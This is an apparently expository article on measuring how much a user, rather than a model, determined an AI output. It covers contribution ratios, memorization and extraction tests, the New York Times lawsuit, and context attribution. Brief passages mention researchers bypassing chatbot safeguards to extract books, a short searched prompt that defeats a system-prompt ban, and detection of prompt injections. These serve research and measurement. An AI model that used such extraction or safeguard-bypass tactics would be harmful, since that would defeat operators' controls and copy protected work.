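The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because the model still has the earlier text as context in the pass without the prompt. Once bare branches and October have appeared in the opening lines, the model can predict more autumn imagery almost as well without the prompt as with it. If the same text ran on for another 200 tokens that carried 400 bits with or without the prompt, the ratio would drop to 180/1,000, or 0.18, even though the user's request was the same.

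The amount of information the user supplied can also be negative. If a user asks for a cheerful poem and gets a bleak one, the request may have made that poem less likely.

### Does the ratio match people's judgments?

Xie and colleagues tested the ratio on four kinds of text, starting from 2,000 source items of each kind. Their inputs ranged from a full draft to only a subject, and the ratio distinguished the more detailed inputs from the less detailed ones. It also agreed with human judgments in 95.93 percent of 1,500 pairs.

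That figure overstates how well the ratio would rank two texts with similar ratios, because the researchers used only pairs whose ratios differed by more than 0.1. Comparing pairs also tests only whether the ratio puts texts in the right order. Squaring every ratio would change 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.09 and 0.36 but leave the agreement with human judges the same. So the result is good evidence that the user determined more of a text with a ratio of 0.6 than of one with 0.3, but no evidence that the user determined twice as much.

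The researchers also tested other models and temperatures. Changing either can change the ratio for the same prompt and text. In an invented example, a model chooses among three words. At a temperature of 1, the word it picks has a probability of 60 percent with the prompt and 20 percent without it. The other two words have probabilities of 30 and 10 percent with the prompt, and 50 and 30 percent without it.

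| Temperature | Probability with the prompt | Probability without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 11% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 47% | 26% | 0.44 |

The user typed the same prompt and got the same word in each row. To compare users across different settings, a researcher could calculate every ratio at a temperature of 1, but for users with other settings, the result would describe a reference model rather than the one they used.

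The testing also covered attempts to game the measure. Padding a prompt with irrelevant words should achieve little, because words that don't make the output more probable remove no bits. A more dangerous trick is to write the prompt afterwards. A user could paste a finished text under the words "Repeat the following" and present that as the original prompt. The model would then give the text a probability close to 1, which would also bring the ratio close to 1. No calculation on the text and the supposed prompt can detect this, so the researcher needs a log that the user could not have altered.

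When the prompt is unknown, a researcher can still estimate the user's minimum contribution by measuring how much surprisal usually remains given a very uninformative prompt. Suppose the text again has 200 tokens and 600 bits of surprisal without a prompt. The researcher gives the same model many requests that name only a subject, and finds that 95 percent of the resulting 200-token texts have at most 450 bits given their own request. If the unknown prompt was at least as informative as these requests, it probably removed at least 150 bits, so the minimum ratio is about 0.25.

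This works better for long texts. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) use a theorem that the surprisal per token of a text sampled from a model converges, as the text grows, on the average entropy of the model's choices along the way. A long text's surprisal per token is therefore unlikely to be far from that average by chance. The estimate still assumes that the model wrote the whole text at the settings the researcher used. It also assumes that a fuller prompt leaves less surprisal, but the same study found that adding more banned words to a request can widen the model's range of choices.

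### When the model has little left to choose

Suppose a model always answers "Write an essay about rivers" with the same essay. Given the prompt, the essay has a probability of 1 and a surprisal of zero, so the ratio is 1. By this measure, the user contributed the whole essay by typing five words. The prompt does determine the output completely, but the model wrote the essay. Similarly, someone who types a catalogue number into a library's computer determines which book appears on the screen without having written any of it.

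Real models come closer to this extreme than one might expect. Yang and colleagues measured a model's branching factor, the effective number of tokens it chooses among at each step. The base-2 logarithm of the branching factor is the entropy per token in bits. They compared older open models from the Llama family before and after alignment tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Tuning typically cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its earlier value. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits per token to about 0.3.

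In one set of models writing stories, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 when developers trained the model on example answers, and to 2.17 after further training on preferences. For a 200-token story, the total drop would reduce the surprisal left after the prompt from about 404 bits to about 224. A prompt that narrows down the subject equally well in both cases might remove 180 bits in each.

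| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Bits the prompt removes | 180 | 180 |
| Bits left given the prompt | 404 | 224 |
| Bits without the prompt | 584 | 404 |
| Ratio | 0.31 | 0.45 |

The user's ratio rises by almost half because the developer made the model more predictable. Two users who sent the same request, one to each model, would get quite different scores even though they specified the same amount. Tuning will not always raise the ratio, since it also makes text more predictable without a prompt. If surprisal with the prompt and surprisal without it fell by the same proportion, the ratio would not change.

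Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, make the problem worse. On multiple-choice exam questions, Yang and colleagues found a lower branching factor in reasoning versions of Llama than in versions that answer directly. The difference held at every length they compared, so longer outputs can't fully explain it. Intermediate steps also make surprisal easy to miscalculate. Once a model has written a plan, its final answer may be nearly certain, so a researcher who calculates the answer's surprisal given that plan will count the model's planning as part of the user's contribution. The correct probability is the answer's average probability over all the plans the model might have written for that prompt, which the researcher has to estimate from many runs.

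Reporting the number of bits alongside the ratio reduces the problem, provided that the baseline is realistic. If the baseline is the model's output without a prompt, the river essay might carry 600 bits, and its ratio of 1 would then imply that a five-word request supplied all 600, which is absurd. A more realistic baseline is the model's average output across everyone's requests. If one request in 1,024 is for an essay about rivers, this essay makes up at least one in every 1,024 outputs, so its surprisal is at most 10 bits.

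The same limit applies to any prompt. A text can't be rarer than the prompt's own frequency multiplied by the text's probability given that prompt:

P(y) ≥ P(x) × P(y|x)

A prompt therefore can't remove more bits than its own surprisal, log₂(1/P(x)). With this baseline, the river essay still has a ratio of 1, but a reader can see that the 1 represents about 10 bits. The usual calculation, which leaves the prompt out, doesn't guarantee this limit because a model without a prompt may behave very differently from the average over real requests.

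The objection also affects arguments about pictures. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over an image made with the generator Midjourney, describes twelve pictures that came from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All show a green ceramic owl pitcher, but its shape, shade of green and eye colour vary. The Office reasons that if one prompt leads to such different pictures, the person who typed it did not determine how they look. That is persuasive, and a low ratio would support the same conclusion. But identical pictures would not show that the user did determine how they look. If Midjourney had returned the same pitcher twelve times, the ratio would be high, but the user would have specified no more of the pitcher than before.

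### Pasted text, predictable sentences and edits

The ratio measures how much the input reduces the surprisal of the output, regardless of where the input came from. Suppose a user pastes in someone else's article and asks for a rewrite in plainer language. The rewrite's surprisal is 600 bits without any input and 90 bits given the article and the instructions, so the ratio is 0.85. Almost none of that reduction need come from the user's own work. If the researcher keeps the article but replaces the instructions with "Rewrite this", the surprisal might be 110 bits. The user's instructions would then account for 20 bits, or about 3 percent of the 600. A short fragment that triggers a memorized passage also produces a high ratio, even though the passage came from the model's training.

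A long conversation creates the same difficulty. If a user asks for an outline, receives one and replies "Good, now write it out", the outline becomes part of the input for the final text. A researcher who counts the whole conversation as the user's input will attribute the model's outline to the user. To avoid this, the researcher must separate the user's messages from the model's and estimate how probable the final text would have been if the user had said something else at each turn.

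Predictable contributions supply little information, even when they are apt. Suppose a user writing a condolence note tells the model to include the sentence "She will be missed by everyone who knew her." If the model would have included it a quarter of the time anyway, the instruction supplies 2 bits. The sentence may be exactly what the family needs to hear, but an instruction to insert ten random letters would supply far more information, about 47 bits.

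A person who writes in a conventional style can still get a high ratio. If the user dictates a whole letter and the model copies it, the letter's surprisal given the input is near zero, so the ratio is near 1 however predictable the letter is. The problem arises in mixed texts, where the user's predictable sentences add fewer bits to the total than the model's less predictable ones.

Users can lower their own ratio by editing the model's output. Suppose the user of the text with 600 bits alone and 420 given the prompt adds a closing sentence that carries 50 bits with or without the prompt. The text now has 650 bits alone and 470 given the prompt, so the ratio falls from 0.30 to 0.28. It falls because the calculation counts only the bits explained by the prompt as the user's, which leaves out the added sentence. With a copy of the model's draft, the researcher can identify that sentence and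 count its 50 bits as the user's, which raises the user's share to 230/650, or 0.35.

### Choosing among outputs

Users who generate many outputs and keep one also supply a limited amount of information. If a particular output has probability p on each run, the chance that it appears at least once in N runs is at most N × p. Even a user who would always pick that output can therefore make it at most N times more probable, which corresponds to supplying at most log₂ N bits. Choosing among ten drafts supplies at most about 3.3 bits, and choosing among 2,400 images at most about 11.

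The average number of bits that selection removes is lower still. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) studies a procedure that draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Earlier researchers had used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, for how far this shifts the distribution of outputs. The paper proves that the formula is an upper limit, not the exact value. For a user with a fixed ranking of all possible outputs, it limits the average number of bits that selection removes to about log₂ n − 1.44(n − 1)/n.

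| Outputs to choose from | Most bits for any one choice | Most bits on average | Highest chance of beating a single new output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 80% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 91% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 99% |
| 2,400 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 99.96% |

The last column comes from another result in the same paper, which limits the chance that the chosen output beats a fresh one to n/(n + 1). This result helps explain why selection feels more important to users than the number of bits it adds would suggest. Someone who keeps the best of ten drafts may prefer it to a fresh draft 91 percent of the time. Yet the choice adds at most 3.3 bits to the 180 that the prompt supplied, and moves the ratio from 0.30 to 0.31. To supply another 60 bits by selection alone, the user would need to read at least 2⁶⁰ drafts, more than a billion billion.

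Selection supplies even less when a model repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the user prefers. More attempts make the preferred output more likely to appear, but they never remove more than 1 bit. In general, selection can't remove more bits than the chosen output had to begin with. A user who picks from a hundred answers by a very predictable model may therefore have almost nothing to choose between.

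A user can supply much more information by choosing in stages than by choosing among complete drafts. If a user builds a text of 30 sentences and picks each one from ten candidates, each choice can supply up to 3.3 bits, for a total of up to about 100. If the prompt supplied 180 of 600 bits, these choices could raise the user's share from 0.30 to 0.47. The user would read 300 sentences, as many as in ten complete drafts, but each choice changes what the model writes next. With complete drafts, the user may have to accept a poor ending to get the best opening.

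This difference matters in the lawsuit over the Midjourney image. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Jason Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four images each time. Allen then picked one image, had Midjourney make four variations of it, and kept one of those. Choosing among the 2,496 images supplied at most 11.3 bits, and choosing among the variations at most 2 more. If Allen had instead chosen an image in each of the 624 rounds, and Midjourney had started the next round from that image, his choices could have supplied up to 1,248 bits. The Office says nothing in the record indicates that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last.

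Allen could still have learned from the earlier pictures and improved the wording. The final prompt would contain that information, so the ratio would count it under the prompt and not under selection. But Allen declined to disclose the prompts, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick. Without them, nobody can work out how much the final prompt contributed. The number of attempts can't be used to work this out, since 624 careful revisions and 624 repetitions of one careless prompt would produce the same number of images.

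### What the ratio can certify

With good records, the ratio can be used to certify how tightly an input constrained an output, for a stated model, settings and baseline. Suppose someone claims to have specified a story in detail, but the log contains only a subject. A low ratio is then strong evidence against the claim, at least if the user neither edited the story nor built it up in stages, because it means the same input could easily have led to many other stories.

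A high ratio is harder to use as evidence because it may come from a detailed draft, a pasted article, a memorized passage or a model whose outputs hardly vary. A researcher can test for low variation by sending the model a much vaguer request on the same subject. If the outputs are still nearly identical, the model's predictability explains much of the ratio. To find out whether the user wrote the input, the researcher needs evidence from outside the model, such as earlier drafts or the source of a pasted document. A high ratio also doesn't show that the user could foresee the result, which limits its use in judging responsibility. The same limit applies to judgments based on a related measure that uses entropy.

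The records therefore have to cover the whole process:

- every message from the user, in order, with the origin of any pasted material;
- the model's replies, including the outputs that the user rejected;
- the system prompt, the model version, the temperature and any other settings;
- the user's edits, with the text before and after each one.

The company that runs the model can best keep the first three, and a researcher could also use a timestamped log to detect a prompt written after the output. Users would have to keep the record of their edits themselves, unless they work in a program that saves each version. The researcher also needs the model's probabilities for the finished text. If the company doesn't provide these, the researcher can substitute an open model, but the ratio then applies to that model, whose output may be more or less predictable than that of the model that wrote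 the text.

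## Recognizing content that came from training

An output may contain Mario, a verse of a famous song or a page of a novel because the user asked for it, because the model tends to produce it, or both. The human contribution ratio can't distinguish these cases, because a memorized passage can also get a high ratio. Researchers have proposed other measures that test the model's contribution more directly. Before using them, it helps to check whether the user pasted the material into the prompt or a chatbot with web search copied it from a page it opened.

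### Characters that the prompt didn't name

Someone who asks an image model for "a video-game plumber in overalls" may get a picture that looks very much like Mario. Wang and Haverals (2025), in *Prompt-Character Divergence*, propose a score for such cases. They use software that measures how similar a picture is to a phrase. The score is a subtraction:

divergence = similarity of the picture to the character's name − similarity of the picture to the prompt

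Suppose the picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "Mario" and 0.25 to the prompt. Its divergence is +0.05, which suggests that the model made the picture more like Mario than the prompt called for. A picture of an ordinary plumber might score 0.18 and 0.29, for a divergence of −0.11. Most real scores are negative, so Wang and Haverals treat a less negative score as more drift towards the character.

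They plot this score against the similarity between the prompt and the character's name, which they use to measure how explicit the prompt was. They class vague prompts with high drift as "model-driven" and explicit prompts with low drift as user-driven.

The test used 20 prompts for each of ten characters, including Mario, Pikachu and Batman. Some prompts were sentences written by a language model, and others were lists of keywords that often accompany the character in image captions. Three open image models each produced one picture per prompt, 600 in total, and three people judged whether each picture resembled the character. The table shows how often the majority saw a resemblance.

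| Prompt | Drift | DeepFloyd-IF | Playground v2.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | High (model-driven) | 76.7% | 62.9% | 54.1% |
| Explicit | High | 77.2% | 78.5% | 66.7% |
| Vague | Low | 19.0% | 18.0% | 15.6% |
| Explicit | Low | 21.4% | 10.3% | 13.9% |

Vague prompts can lead to recognizable characters, so a filter that blocks only explicit requests would miss many of them. But the gap between 76.7 and 19.0 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the score includes the picture's similarity to the character's name. Pictures that resemble the character will therefore tend to score high whether the resemblance came from the user or the model. Even so, the score's correlation with the human labels was only 0.51 to 0.65, depending on the model, compared with up to 0.89 for GPT-4.1-mini when asked directly about resemblance. Wang and Haverals expected the lower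 correlation because they designed their score to show drift rather than to detect likeness.

The weaker part of the method is the measure of explicitness, which is used to decide whether to attribute a likeness to the model. One test prompt describes a plumber with a moustache, a red cap with an emblem and blue overalls, in a video game scene with pipes and coins. Almost anyone would recognize Mario, but the prompt's similarity to the name is only 0.057, among the lowest in the study. A list of keywords including "batmobile" and "Batarang" scores 0.644 for Batman. The method would therefore treat a careful description of Mario as a vague prompt and attribute the likeness to the model.

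The method also fails when the user types only the character's name. The prompt and the name are then identical, so the divergence is zero whatever the picture shows. Because most scores are negative, zero counts as high drift, and the method puts this plain request in the group where user and model share responsibility.

Another problem is that Wang and Haverals set the boundaries between the groups at each model's median, so half of a model's pictures count as high drift even if the model rarely copies a character. The average score was −0.079 for DeepFloyd-IF and −0.106 for Playground v2.5, so a picture scoring −0.09 could be low drift on one and high drift on the other. Results also varied widely by character, with raters seeing a resemblance in 76.7 percent of the pictures for Batman and Spider-Man but only 20 to 22 percent for Pikachu and Tinkerbell. The score can help an artist decide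 which pictures to check, but it is poor evidence of who caused a likeness.

### Passages longer than their prompts

Text allows a stricter test because a researcher can check for an exact copy. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, look for the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given passage under greedy decoding. Their adversarial compression ratio is the number of tokens in the passage divided by the number in that prompt. They count the passage as memorized if the ratio is above 1, meaning a prompt shorter than the passage can produce it.

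Suppose a 6-token prompt makes a model output a 60-token passage. The ratio of output to prompt length is 60/6 = 10. Six tokens are unlikely to specify 60 others, so most of the passage probably comes from the weights. If a user instead pastes the whole passage after a 4-token instruction to repeat it, the prompt has 64 tokens and the ratio is 60/64, or about 0.94. In that case the output isn't evidence of memorization, because the prompt already contains the passage.

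The researchers look for short prompts with a token-swapping search like that of Bhargava and colleagues. After a success, the search tries a prompt one token shorter, and after a failure, it allows five more tokens. It may miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the one it finds. If the shortest prompt it found in the example had 12 tokens, the researchers would report a ratio of 5 instead of 10.

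A predictable text might also have a short prompt without being memorized. The researchers acknowledge that "count from 1 to 1000" produces a very long output, and they leave such cases aside. As a check, they tested sentences from news articles published after the models' training, as well as random strings of tokens, and never found a prompt shorter than the target. For Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, they found a shorter prompt for almost half of a set of famous quotations.

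The test can also detect text that a model's weights contain but that the model doesn't usually output. When a system prompt told Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotations, an ordinary request for one failed. The search still found a prompt of a few tokens that produced a quotation, about as short as the one it found without the system prompt. An operator can therefore make a passage harder for users to get without removing it from the weights.

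A high ratio is good evidence that a passage came from training, but it is little help in predicting how often users will see the passage, because few users would type the odd prompts the search finds.

### The chance of success on each try

Extraction probability measures how likely a model is to reproduce a passage when given a particular prompt. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) give a model 50 tokens from a book and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. They repeat this every ten characters through the book.

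A model is unlikely to produce a long exact match unless it assigns high probability to nearly every token. At 90 percent per token, a 50-token continuation has a probability of about 0.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues count a continuation as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. To see whether coincidence could produce probabilities this high, they tested Llama models on a novel published after the models' training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no continuation reached 10⁻¹³ percent.

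Across 14 open models and 200 books, most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for some famous ones. Continuations with a probability of at least 50 percent covered 43 percent of the first Harry Potter novel, compared with 0.12 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, and with a short program adding the chapter headings, the model reproduced nearly the whole book. The same model had memorized only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from the collection that contained these books. An average over many works can therefore hide one that the model has memorized almost completely.

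Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, convert the probability into a number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per try | Tries for an even chance | Tries for a 95% chance | Average number of tries needed |
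|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 1,000 |

If the passage has a 0.001 probability of appearing on each try, a user has an even chance of seeing it within 693 tries. The average number of tries needed is higher, at 1,000, because some users may need several thousand.

These numbers hold for one prompt and one decoding procedure. Cooper and colleagues note that some passages with a probability near 0.001 under ordinary sampling appear on the first try when the decoding method searches for the most probable continuation. Exact matching also counts a copy with one changed word as a failure. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) instead calculates a lower bound on the probability of a near-copy, using much less computation than generating thousands of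 outputs.

Commercial chatbots often don't reveal the probabilities needed for these calculations, so researchers have to examine their output instead. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, found that two of four commercial models continued the text of books when simply asked, while the other two refused unless the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

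The number of tries needed to get a copy may affect who is responsible for it. Cooper and colleagues think the case against the developer is stronger when simple prompts are enough, and cite GEMA v. OpenAI, a German lawsuit over song lyrics. If someone runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one copy, they think that person should probably share the responsibility. But they also point out that if a million people each try once, with a 0.001 probability of getting the passage, about 1,000 will get it without trying hard. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no number of tries at which extraction becomes "reasonable", because the acceptable risk is lower for personal information than for a common phrase.

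### How many attempts The New York Times needed

This question arises in the lawsuit that the New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The complaint included chatbot outputs that closely matched Times articles. OpenAI responded in January 2024 that the newspaper may have "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts" (Fortune, 2024). In February, OpenAI told the court that the Times had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit*, 2024). The Times replied in March that the first few words or sentences of its articles were enough to elicit memorized stories (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts*, 2024).

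Both accounts could be true, because the total number of attempts doesn't show how easily the model reproduces any one article. Suppose the Times made 20,000 attempts. If all of them were for one article and only one succeeded, the chance per try was around 0.005 percent, and OpenAI could fairly call the result an anomaly. But suppose the Times tried 1,000 articles 20 times each, and the model reproduced 100 of them on half of the tries and the other 900 never. The examples would still be a selection from 20,000 attempts, but anyone who used the same prompt for one of those 100 articles would have an even chance of getting it on the first try. To tell these cases apart, the court would need the number of tries and successes for each article and each prompt.

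The Times's reply also leaves the user as part of the explanation for the output, because someone who pastes the opening of an article to get the rest has chosen that article.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*, filed in September 2026, reports that the company's expert found 24 verbatim passages from the publishers' works in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 0.00012 percent. Experts for the Times and the other news publishers in the case found similar or lower rates. If the sample is sound, this is strong evidence that people rarely receive such passages. It is weaker evidence about how often attempts to get one succeed, because the rate also depends on how many people try. The rate would be the same if only 48 conversations had included an attempt and half had succeeded.

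Deliberate tests address that question better, and they mostly favour OpenAI. Its expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen works and found copying in none of the more than 68,000 outputs. The expert also used more than 9,400 prompts designed to force copying from 19 works, and obtained an average of 2.3 percent of their content. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, averaging under 4.4 percent of each one's text.

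A typical article therefore seems hard to extract. But these are averages, and Cooper and colleagues' results for books show that individual works can differ greatly from the average. The Times alone claims about 6 million articles, according to the trade news site PPC Land, so even 1 percent would be 60,000.

The publishers also dispute the sample of conversations. In July 2026 the news plaintiffs asked the court to penalize OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted or compressed billions of conversations and obstructed the sampling. They are waiting for a decision on that motion before pressing their claims about OpenAI's outputs. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in early November that the court had not yet ruled on the main motions.

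### What the user intended

None of these measures can show what a user wanted. Suppose two people type "a video-game plumber in overalls" and get the same picture of Mario. One wanted Mario and left out the name to avoid a filter, and the other wanted an original character for a game. Any score based on the prompt and picture will be the same for both people.

The two people's reactions to the picture are better evidence. Someone who wanted an original character may reject it or ask for a different cap and moustache, while someone who wanted Mario has no reason to. Earlier messages can also help, for example if the user first asked for Mario by name and the model refused.

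The number of attempts a person makes to get a passage can be evidence of intent. If the passage appears about once in 1,000 tries, nothing in the outputs shows which one is accurate, as Cooper and colleagues observe. A person who picks it out probably has the original to compare it with, and was probably looking for a copy. But someone who gets the passage on the first try may not recognize it as another person's work.

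## Tracing one output to parts of its input

Tests for memorized text can show that a passage came from training, but many disputed statements come from the input, which often has several authors. When a customer asks a shop's chatbot about returning a lamp, the model receives the operator's system prompt, the customer's message and perhaps a page retrieved from the shop's website by a search tool. If the chatbot gives the wrong return deadline, the shop needs to know where the error came from. Researchers can trace it by changing parts of the input and measuring whether the model becomes less likely to give that deadline.

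### Removing one part at a time

The researcher divides the input into parts, usually sentences, and records who wrote each one. The researcher then chooses one statement in the answer to explain, since different statements can have different origins. The researcher calculates the statement's probability given the whole input and the answer text before the statement, then removes one part of the input and recalculates the probability. The increase in the statement's surprisal is the removed part's leave-one-out score.

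Suppose the chatbot writes "You can return the lamp within 60 days", and the researcher wants to explain why it wrote "60 days". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Part removed | Written by | Probability of "60 days" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.80 | |
| "Be brief and friendly." | Operator | 0.78 | 0.04 bits |
| "I bought the lamp 40 days ago." | Customer | 0.79 | 0.02 bits |
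| "We accept returns for 60 days." | Author of the retrieved page | 0.05 | 4 bits |

The deadline came from the retrieved page. A high score means that a sentence led the model to make the statement, not that the sentence supports it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a source. If the page had allowed 60 days only for exchanges and the model had applied this to refunds, someone checking citations would find no support for the answer, but the misread sentence would still have a high leave-one-out score.

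Deleting a sentence can leave a text that makes little sense, so the researcher may replace the sentence with a neutral one instead. This choice of baseline affects the score. If the company doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, the researcher can estimate them from repeated runs.

When an output repeats a statement, the researcher should trace the first occurrence. If the chatbot gives the deadline in its first sentence and again in its third, removing the retrieved page may hardly affect the third sentence, because the model can copy the deadline from the first.

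### When two sentences ask for the same thing

Leave-one-out scores can miss a cause when the input contains a duplicate of it. Suppose the operator's system prompt and the user both ask for answers in French. Either request is enough, and with neither the model answers in English. Removing only one changes nothing, so each scores 0, even though together they completely determine the language.

Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, deal with this by measuring each part's effect in different company. Imagine adding the parts to an empty input in a random order, and recording how much each one raises the statement's probability when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

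φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, and v(S) is the statement's probability when the input contains only the parts in the set S. The sum covers every set S that leaves out part i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i, and the second is the amount part i adds to the probability when it joins S.

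With two sentences, S is either empty or contains the other sentence, and each case has a weight of 1/2. A request for French raises the probability from 0 to 1 when added to an empty input, but changes nothing when added after the other request. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, and the other sentence has the same value.

This number doesn't show whether the sentences duplicate each other or depend on each other. Suppose instead that the operator tells the model to answer in French only if a message contains the code F7, and the user types F7. The model would not have answered in French without both the operator's instruction and the user's code.

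| | Both ask for French | Each needs the other |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of French with neither sentence | 0 | 0 |
| With one sentence | 1 | 0 |
| With both | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out score of each, as a change in probability | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first case, the user would have received French even without the request, but in the second, they would have received English if they had left out the code. Reporting both kinds of score, or the full table of probabilities, shows this difference.

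### Estimating scores from random removals

Exact Shapley values require the probability for every combination of parts. This is easy with three parts, such as the operator's text, the user's text and the retrieved text, because they have only eight combinations. If the parts are 98 individual sentences, there are about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations, which is too many to compute.

ContextCite needs far fewer calculations. It creates random versions of the supplied documents, keeping each sentence with a 50% chance, and calculates the probability of the original statement for each version. It then fits a linear model that predicts the result by adding up the weights of the sentences present, and uses these weights as the attribution scores.

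The linear model predicts log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a linear model of the probability p could predict values below 0 or above 1. In the example with two requests for French, such a model would give each sentence a weight of 1/2 and predict a probability of 1.25 when both are present. Even with log-odds, a linear model can't represent the fact that a second request adds nothing to the first.

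ContextCite also uses a fitting method called LASSO, which penalizes large weights and sets many to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed only 32 random versions of the text to find the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98 removals.

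Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used ContextCite to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to override the user's request. The method ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part of the text more than 95 percent of the time. Such an instruction is part of the prompt but, like a pasted article, isn't the user's own work.

ContextCite keeps the user's question in every version of the prompt and scores only the supplied documents. To measure the user's influence, a researcher also has to remove sentences from the user's message.

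### Checking the scores

Researchers can test attribution scores by removing the highest-ranked sentences together and measuring how far the statement's probability falls. If removing one method's top three sentences causes a bigger fall than removing another's, the first method has found more important sentences. Removing several at once matters when two sentences make the same request. Removing either one alone changes little, so a leave-one-out ranking would put both at the bottom, and removing its top choices would leave both in place.

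A second test removes new random sets of sentences from the input. The researcher adds up the scores of the sentences left in each version, ranks the versions by this total and by the output's actual probability, and compares the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that required several documents, and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples of each. Using 32 random versions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and the other methods they tried. One of those methods used attention, the weights with which a model combines information from earlier tokens. It came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so attention is not a reliable substitute for removing text.

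Both tests define importance by the effect of removing text, so they can't show that a passage contains information the model would have produced anyway.

### When the model already knows the content

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller tested this problem in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (July 2026) by controlling what models learned. They paired each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with six passages, three from a collection they trained the models on and three from a collection they kept out of that training. They shuffled the six passages and had GPT-4o join them into one document, with markers showing where each one began.

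The researchers compared three models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, before and after this training. Accuracy without any passages rose from 42.2 to 76.6 percent for Llama and from 53.8 to 96.8 percent for Qwen3-8B, so both had learned a lot of relevant material.

ContextCite was tested along with three other methods. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores with less computation. TracLLM repeatedly divides the text in half and keeps the most promising pieces, scoring each by the effect of removing it and by its effect on its own. TokenShapley calculates a version of Shapley values by comparing the model's internal representations of the answer and the passages, without removing any text from the input.

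The researchers checked whether the top-ranked passages were enough for the original models to answer correctly, and whether the models needed them. TracLLM did best on a combination of these checks in seven of nine settings. For Qwen3-32B, the three passages TracLLM ranked highest improved accuracy as much as all six did. Removing those three eliminated only 44 percent of the improvement, because the remaining passages could supply much of the same information.

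The researchers then compared each method's rankings of the passages before and after training. Their measure of agreement runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the ranking. Two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.32 on this measure.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
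| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Several of these figures are barely above chance. TracLLM, the best method on the original models, had some of the least stable rankings. The scores also tended to fall after training for the three methods that use the probability of the answer, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly.

Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned the same facts. Their objection is fair if people read the scores as measures of support. But a score meant to show whether removing the passage would change this model's answer should fall once the model can give the same answer without it. The size of the change is also hard to interpret without a comparison to training on unrelated text, which might shift the rankings too.

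In the study's last test, the researchers checked whether scores can show where knowledge came from. They used each method's scores to assign one of two labels, reasoning that a relevant passage with little effect probably repeats something the model has learned. The best result was 52 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Changing the cut-off between the labels would not have helped, at least on the two smaller models.

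This test was hard because it used only questions that the trained model could answer without any passages. The model may not have needed the passages from the other collection either, so both kinds could get low scores. Even so, a low score has at least two explanations: the passage was irrelevant, or the model had already learned the same information in training.

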